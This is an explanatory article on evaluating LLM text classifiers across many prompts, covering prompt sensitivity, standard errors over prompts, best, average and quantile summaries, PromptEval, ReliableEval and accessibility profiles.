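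The protocol is a more likely cause of the low BTZSC score than a lack of ability, because a model that reaches 87% on such similar sentences can presumably tell a good review from a bad one. This doesn't prove that the prompt caused the low score, since the two tests used different selections of reviews and different scoring rules as well as different prompts. Their main metrics also differ, but this hardly matters here because the model's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes was also close to 50%.

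A preference for one letter doesn't explain the macro F1 of 0.49 well. If "positive" were always option A, a model that always chose A would score about 0.33 on a balanced set. It could score about 0.5 if the software shuffled the options for each review, but Aarab doesn't mention shuffling. The model may instead have trouble because the two options are nearly identical sentences. For Amazon reviews, both describe the overall sentiment within the review and differ only in the last word. Topic and intent labels differ more, which may make them easier for a small model to tell apart.

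If Llama 3.2 had scored 0.87 on the five two-class sentiment datasets, its overall average would have been about 0.52 instead of 0.43, level with some of the entailment models. Like Llama 3.2, Phi-4-mini scores near chance on sentiment, but it scores 0.42 on BANKING77. Qwen3-4B, which is about the same size as Phi-4-mini, averages 0.65. Aarab attributes gaps like this to the models' design and instruction tuning, but a prompt that happens to suit Qwen could also produce them.

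Even the best LLM, Mistral-Nemo, has an odd result. It scored 0.95 on the long film reviews in IMDB but 0.54 on the short ones in Rotten Tomatoes. Text length can't fully explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B scored 0.87 on Rotten Tomatoes and a much smaller entailment model scored 0.84. If Mistral-Nemo had scored 0.90 there, its average would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.69, and it would have narrowly beaten the reranker on the 18 datasets with fewer classes.

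A fairer test would need more than one prompt for each LLM and more than one wording of the label sentences for embedding and entailment models, because any single wording might suit some models badly.

### Would reasoning change the comparison?

BTZSC takes each LLM's label from a single next-token prediction, so the model cannot reason first. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested how much reasoning helps zero-shot classification. It used AG News, TREC, SST-2 and two sets of tweets, one for detecting irony and the other sarcasm. The nine LLMs tested included small open models and large commercial ones such as GPT-5.2.

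Every method used a temperature of 0.9 and the same basic template, with an instruction to choose exactly one label from a list. In the simplest method, the model gives the label directly. Chain-of-thought adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Self-consistency generates several chains of thought and takes a majority vote, while tree-of-thought explores several lines of reasoning and follows the most promising one. Of the other three methods, one organizes the reasoning as a graph, one combines several separate clues, and one allows a much longer chain of thought.

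Guo and colleagues describe the gains from chain-of-thought and self-consistency on large models as consistent but limited, typically 1% to 3%. Their chain-of-thought results are weaker. Across the five large models and five datasets, chain-of-thought raised macro F1 in 15 of 25 cases, and the average gain over all 25 was 0.5 points. DeepSeek V3.2 accounts for that whole gain, and the other four models got slightly worse on average. On AG News, GPT-5.2 did best with no reasoning (87.9).

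Tree-of-thought prompting often lowered scores substantially. For example, it reduced GPT-4o mini's macro F1 on AG News from 82.8 to 48.0. On sarcasm, it raised Qwen3-8B from 32.0 to 67.7, but this is not strong evidence that reasoning helps with subtle language. Qwen3-8B started at 32% accuracy on a two-class task, so reversing every answer would have given 68%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from removing a strong bias toward the wrong label.

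The shared template makes these comparisons better controlled than most, but it doesn't suit every method equally. Its instruction to output exactly one label conflicts with the instruction to think step by step. A temperature of 0.9 also adds random errors to single direct answers, and a majority vote removes many such errors, so some of self-consistency's gain may come from the voting rather than the reasoning.

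The reported precision may also be unreliable. Guo and colleagues say they ran every configuration five times, but three of the GPT-5.2 methods have a standard deviation of exactly zero on every dataset. At a temperature of 0.9, a single run is a more likely explanation than five runs with identical scores.

Many of the reasoning methods also used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer. BTZSC left reasoning out, which probably didn't disadvantage its LLMs much on ordinary topic and sentiment labels, though the smaller models' results vary too much to be sure.

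The only model and dataset that the two benchmarks share are Qwen3-8B and AG News. The model's macro F1 was 0.85 in BTZSC, where the software compared letter probabilities, and 0.78 in *TextReasoningBench*, where the model wrote its answer directly. Nearly all the accuracies in *TextReasoningBench* fit multiples of 0.2%, so it probably used only about 500 articles. The standard error would then be almost 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 7-point gap. The BTZSC protocol gave the higher score, so its prompt doesn't put LLMs at a disadvantage on every dataset. The gap is also larger than the 5 points between the best LLM and the best reranker in BTZSC.

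## How can a benchmark score a model over many prompts?

BTZSC tested every LLM with a single prompt, so a low score may mean only that the prompt suited the model badly. An evaluator can instead sample several prompts from a pool of reasonable ones and report how the scores are distributed. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for tasks that involve several documents, was an early example. It randomly draws a value for each of five prompt settings and builds a new test set from every draw.

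### The error of an average over prompts

Suppose a model's accuracy, averaged over all the prompts in the pool, is *p*. Prompt *j* has a true accuracy of *p* + *d*ⱼ, where the deviations *d*ⱼ average zero and have a variance of σ². A test on *n* random items adds a sampling error *e*, whose variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the evaluator runs *K* prompts on the same items, the average score is

*p* + (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ)/*K* + *e*.

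The average of *K* independent deviations has a variance of σ²/*K*. Since *e* is independent of them, the variances add up:

standard error = √(σ²/*K* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This assumes that the prompts and items are independent random draws, and that a prompt's deviation doesn't depend on which items the evaluator drew. It also assumes that *e* is the same under every prompt. But some answers flip between prompts, and these flips partly cancel out, so the formula slightly overstates the error when *K* is more than 1. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a fuller model with a separate term for these flips. That term shrinks as the number of items or prompts grows.

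The base Llama 3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 85.4% on SST-2 with the ten instructive prompts that Pecher and colleagues used, and a standard deviation of 4.3 points between prompts. The validation split of SST-2 has 872 items, so the item term is √(0.854 × 0.146/872), or 1.2 points. The standard errors are

- one prompt: √(4.3² + 1.2²) = 4.5 points
- ten prompts: √(4.3²/10 + 1.2²) = 1.8 points.

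More items can't replace more prompts. As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero, but σ²/*K* stays the same, so with one prompt the standard error never falls below 4.3 points. Four designs show the difference:

| Design | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 872 items | 872 | 4.5 |
| One prompt, 8,720 items | 8,720 | 4.3 |
| Ten prompts, each on the same 872 items | 8,720 | 1.8 |
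| Ten prompts, each on its own tenth of 872 items | 872 | 1.8 |

The last design takes no more compute than an ordinary run. Each prompt gets only about 87 items, too few to score the prompts separately, but the average over all ten is about as precise as in the design that takes ten times the compute.

Ten prompts give only a rough estimate of σ. If accuracies follow a bell curve and the measured standard deviation is 4.3 points, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.9 to 7.8. To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same prompts and measure how much the gap between their scores varies. If model A leads model B by 4, 4 and −2 points under three prompts, the average lead is 2 points, with a standard error of 2 points from the prompts alone.

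The prompt term is sometimes small. Messing ran four prompts on a pool of 200 MMLU questions and got accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. The terms that involve prompts made up only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score, so adding questions was the best use of the budget until the pool ran out. But this share depends on the number of questions. The item error is about 2.5 points with 200 questions, but it would be 0.3 on the full test of 14,042. That is less than the standard deviation across prompts, which the four accuracies suggest is roughly 0.7 points.

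If a language model judges the answers, the choice of judge adds a similar source of error. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), the error that comes from how particular judges treat particular systems can be reduced only by adding judges, not items. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark with three judges, differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance and differences between prompts less than 0.5%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot run to find the largest source of variance before spending the budget.

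### Best, average and combined scores

An evaluator can summarize a model's scores over many prompts in several ways. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the choice should depend on who will use the result. They tested 16 open instruction-tuned models on tasks from three benchmarks, and four OpenAI models on a smaller scale.

For two of the benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new versions of the original instructions in three ways. In the first, it rephrased the instruction directly. In the second, it described the task and then wrote instructions for it. The third split the second method into three separate calls, one of which used examples of inputs and outputs. Together, the methods produced more than 200 versions per task on average. A person checked every version and accepted 90% of those for LMentry, a set of simple language tasks such as finding a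 rhyme, and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The surviving versions could still produce very different scores. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a given letter lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. The original wording wasn't typical either, since for the OpenAI models it beat the estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

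Mizrahi and colleagues define three summaries:

- best = highest accuracy over all prompts
- average = mean accuracy over all prompts
- combined = best × (1 − (best − average)).

The best score suits a developer who will build one application around one fixed prompt and can search for a good one. The average suits developers of a language model who want to show how it performs with whatever wording people use. The combined score suits someone choosing a model for a platform with many tasks, where the model should be able to do well without depending on a particular wording.

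On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest best score, but their averages were very low. The third row of this table is an invented model for comparison:

| Model | Best | Average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Invented model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The invented model comes last on the best score and first on the other two. Mizrahi and colleagues saw the same pattern across LMentry. LLaMA-based models could compete with T5-based models on their best prompts but fell behind on average, because many paraphrases gave the LLaMA-based models accuracies close to zero. Some of those near-zero scores may be formatting failures. On most tasks, the top three models under the original instruction also differed from the top three by best or average score.

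A model's score on its best prompt needs the most caution, because it is partly luck. Each accuracy comes from at most 100 items. If 240 prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the highest accuracy could be about 14 points above its true value. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new items.

They also estimated the average for the OpenAI models by drawing one paraphrase at random for each item, so a pass over the test needed no more model calls than a normal run. They repeated this 20 times. This method is a more extreme version of the fourth design above, with a different prompt for nearly every item.

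### Estimating the whole distribution

Quantiles show how low a model scores on its worst prompts, which an average does not. The 5% quantile is the score that 5% of prompts fall at or below, and the 50% quantile is the median. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest reading the 5% quantile as the result for a user who knows nothing about writing prompts, the median as the typical result, and the 95% quantile as the result an expert could reach.

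Measuring quantiles directly by running 100 templates on all of MMLU takes 1.4 million calls. Dividing a small number of calls among the templates works for estimating the average, but not for quantiles. With 200 calls for one subject, each of the 100 templates gets two questions, so its raw accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the spread of these numbers is nearly all noise.

The method that Maia Polo and colleagues propose, PromptEval, fills in the missing results with a model from educational testing, where not every student answers every question. In its simplest form, each prompt has a quality θ and each item a difficulty β, and

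P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

On an item with β = 0, a prompt with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer and a prompt with θ = 2 has an 88% chance. On an easier item with β = −2, the chances are 95% and 98%, so the better prompt helps less. The method has four steps:

1. Choose which prompt-item pairs to run, always taking a prompt and an item with the fewest runs so far.
2. Fit all the θ and β values to the results by logistic regression, which takes seconds on a laptop.
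3. Score each prompt by combining its observed answers with the predicted probabilities for the items it didn't get.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantiles.

For example, suppose a model answers two of 100 questions with a given prompt and gets both right. If the predictions for the other 98 average 0.70, the prompt's estimated accuracy is (2 + 98 × 0.70)/100 = 70.6%, not 100%. Better versions of PromptEval also describe each prompt by features, such as whether it contains colons or dashes, so that results for one prompt help estimate accuracy for similar ones.

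Maia Polo and colleagues compared these estimates with complete data from three benchmarks. For 100 MMLU templates, PromptEval estimated quantiles accurately using as many model calls as two to four ordinary runs, or 2% to 4% of the calls needed to run all the templates. Estimating the median took the fewest calls, and estimating the extreme quantiles took the most. PromptEval's advantage over raw averages was smaller with 20 templates than with 100.

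The simple model assumes that a better prompt is better on every item. That is wrong for many items, since Sadrieh found that more than half of the variation on single items remained after ranking the templates. PromptEval can still estimate a prompt's overall accuracy well if its errors on different items cancel out, and comparisons with complete data suggest they mostly do. But it wouldn't be a good way to find out which items an LLM gets wrong with a particular prompt.

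Averaging over subjects can also hide how much a model's accuracy depends on the template. In the full MMLU data, which cover 15 open models, Llama 3 70B Instruct came first under all 100 templates when accuracy was averaged over all subjects. Within a single subject, however, a model's best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points.

### How many prompts are enough?

PromptEval starts from a fixed pool of prompts, while *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) addresses how many prompts to draw from a pool too large to run in full. It defines an evaluation as reliable if its average score has at least a 90% chance of being within 1 percentage point of the average over the whole pool. The 90% requirement also applies to the variance, which must be within 0.01 of the pool's variance when accuracy is measured from 0 to 1.

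In their recipe, the evaluator first chooses the margin and the probability, then decides which prompt settings may vary. The evaluator runs one reference model on 100 random draws of those settings and treats their average score as the truth. For each smaller number *n*, the evaluator takes subsets of *n* draws and checks how far their averages differ from the average of all 100. The evaluator then picks the smallest *n* for which 95% of the subsets stay within the margin, which is slightly stricter than the 90% in the definition. Every other model needs only that many draws, and the evaluator reports the median and spread of its scores.

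Under a bell-curve approximation, the average stays within 1 point 95% of the time when *n* is about (1.96σ)², where σ is the standard deviation in points. That is 4 prompts for a standard deviation of 1 point, but 71 for the 4.3 points in the Llama example.

The recipe can understate the number of prompts needed, because it draws the subsets from the same 100 runs whose average it treats as the true score. The average of 90 runs will always be close to the average of the 100 that include them. In the Llama example, the recipe would stop at about 42 prompts instead of 71. The error is small when only a few prompts are needed.

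Lior and colleagues tested five large models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks with five solved examples in each prompt. The number of draws needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as Llama 3.3 70B, so researchers could find a safe number for the larger model by testing the smaller, cheaper one. This may not hold across model families, since both are Llama models.

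The models' score ranges often overlapped, and Lior and colleagues conclude that there was often no definite winner. Overlap alone doesn't show this, because some prompts may raise or lower every model's score by the same amount, which widens the ranges without changing the models' ranking.

### The same average, spread differently over items

Faghih and colleagues look at how success is distributed over the items instead of the prompts. In October 2026, they proposed measuring each question's accessibility, *A*, which is the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. The set of these shares over a benchmark is the model's accessibility profile, and its mean is the ordinary average over wordings. Two further summaries describe what happens over *k* random wordings of the same question:

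- Access@*k*, the chance that at least one answer is right: the mean of 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ
- Reliable@*k*, the chance that all *k* are right: the mean of *A*ᵏ.

Suppose one model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and never the rest, while another answers every question correctly under 60% of its wordings:

| Model | Average | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or never right | 60% | 60% | 60% |
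| Right 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The second model is much better if something can check each answer and trigger another attempt, as a test suite does for code, but the first is better if a wrong answer would go unnoticed. A company that sorts customer messages usually can't check each label, so Reliable@*k* is closer to what it needs.

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions and kept the instructions fixed. In text classification, evaluators wouldn't normally reword the review, but they can apply the same formulas to prompt templates. *A* is then the share of templates under which the model labels a review correctly.

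They tested about 20 models on each of six benchmarks, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. On MMLU, the median model answered 37% of questions correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. Random variation in the output explained only part of this. When Qwen3 8B answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to two different wordings.

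Of 118 pairs of models with averages within 2 points of each other, 53% changed order between Access@5 and Reliable@5. With *k* = 2, the two measures always add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, whichever leads on one measure must trail on the other. Near-ties therefore tend to reverse even when the differences are tiny, which makes the 53% less striking. Only 11 of the pairs had gaps of more than 2 points in both directions. The largest reversal was between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Their averages were within 0.1 points, but the older model was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

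The profiles add little to a ranking of models by overall ability, because ordinary accuracy and the average over wordings gave almost the same order (τ between 0.90 and 0.99). The profiles are more useful for choosing between two models that accuracy can't separate.

### Who decides which prompts belong to the pool?

All these methods depend on which prompts are in the pool. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty shifts from choosing a single prompt to choosing the set of prompts. If the pool in the Llama example also included the ten terse prompts that Pecher and colleagues tested, the average would drop from 85.4% to 77.3%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The standard error accounts for the draw of prompts from the pool, but not for the choice of pool.

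Choosing a single prompt is even more arbitrary than choosing a pool. An evaluator can make the choice of pool less arbitrary with a rule such as Messing's, which groups prompts only if they have the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The terse and instructive prompts would then form separate pools, because only the instructive ones name the permitted labels. Publishing the pool lets readers recompute the average without the prompts they object to. A few bad prompts may not affect rankings much. When Mizrahi and colleagues put back the paraphrases that their annotator had rejected, the model rankings barely changed except on one task.

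Another objection is that many of the prompts are unnatural. Software that combines separators, numbering styles and phrasings at random can produce prompts that nobody would write, and weighting them the same as normal prompts exaggerates the variation users would see. Romanou and colleagues also found that damage such as typos lowers accuracy more than paraphrasing does, so including damaged prompts can change the result a lot.

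Whether such prompts should count depends on who writes the prompt in practice. A company's developers write a classification template once and can proofread it, so misspelled templates don't belong in the main pool. Real customers' messages contain typos, so the test items should too. Strange layouts can still be useful as a separate stress test, for example to detect a model trained on one benchmark's exact format. Faghih and colleagues point out that even natural-sounding paraphrases aren't a sample of what people write. They suggest weighting wordings by how often users choose them, but most evaluators don't have the usage data to do this.

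### Is it worth the cost?

Running a large model on every item with every prompt can be too expensive, especially if it reasons at length before each answer. An evaluator can instead estimate the average score across prompts by dividing the items among them. Models can still be compared item by item if every model gets the same prompt for a given item. Faghih and colleagues made a similar saving for their profiles by using two wordings for half of the questions, which requires as many answers as one ordinary run. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this estimated the average, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points for every model. That is accurate enough to describe one model but not to distinguish models with similar scores.

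Quantiles cost more to estimate, but two to four runs are affordable for most benchmarks. Lior and colleagues list total fees of $60 each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3, $100 for GPT-4o, and $420 for Llama 3.3 70B, which was used for the 100 reference runs. If two models are 20 points apart, one clear prompt of the kind OLMES specifies is usually enough, and extra runs are more useful for models with close scores.

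### The average or the best?

A developer who tunes the prompt will never use an average one, so the average can understate the score that developer would get. Mizrahi and colleagues accept this and recommend the best score for that case. But the best score depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried. In the Llama example, if scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten prompts is expected to score 6.6 points above the average, and the best of 100 is expected to score 10.8 points above it. The 95% quantile is about 7 points above the average however many prompts there are, so it is better for comparing results from different numbers of prompts.

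Finding the best prompt also takes labeled data, and Du and colleagues found that the best prompt often changes from one sample to the next. A developer with labeled examples can tune a prompt for each candidate model, using the same number of attempts for each, and compare the results on new items. For someone without labels, the average and lower quantiles of the scores across prompts are more useful for planning than the best prompt's score.
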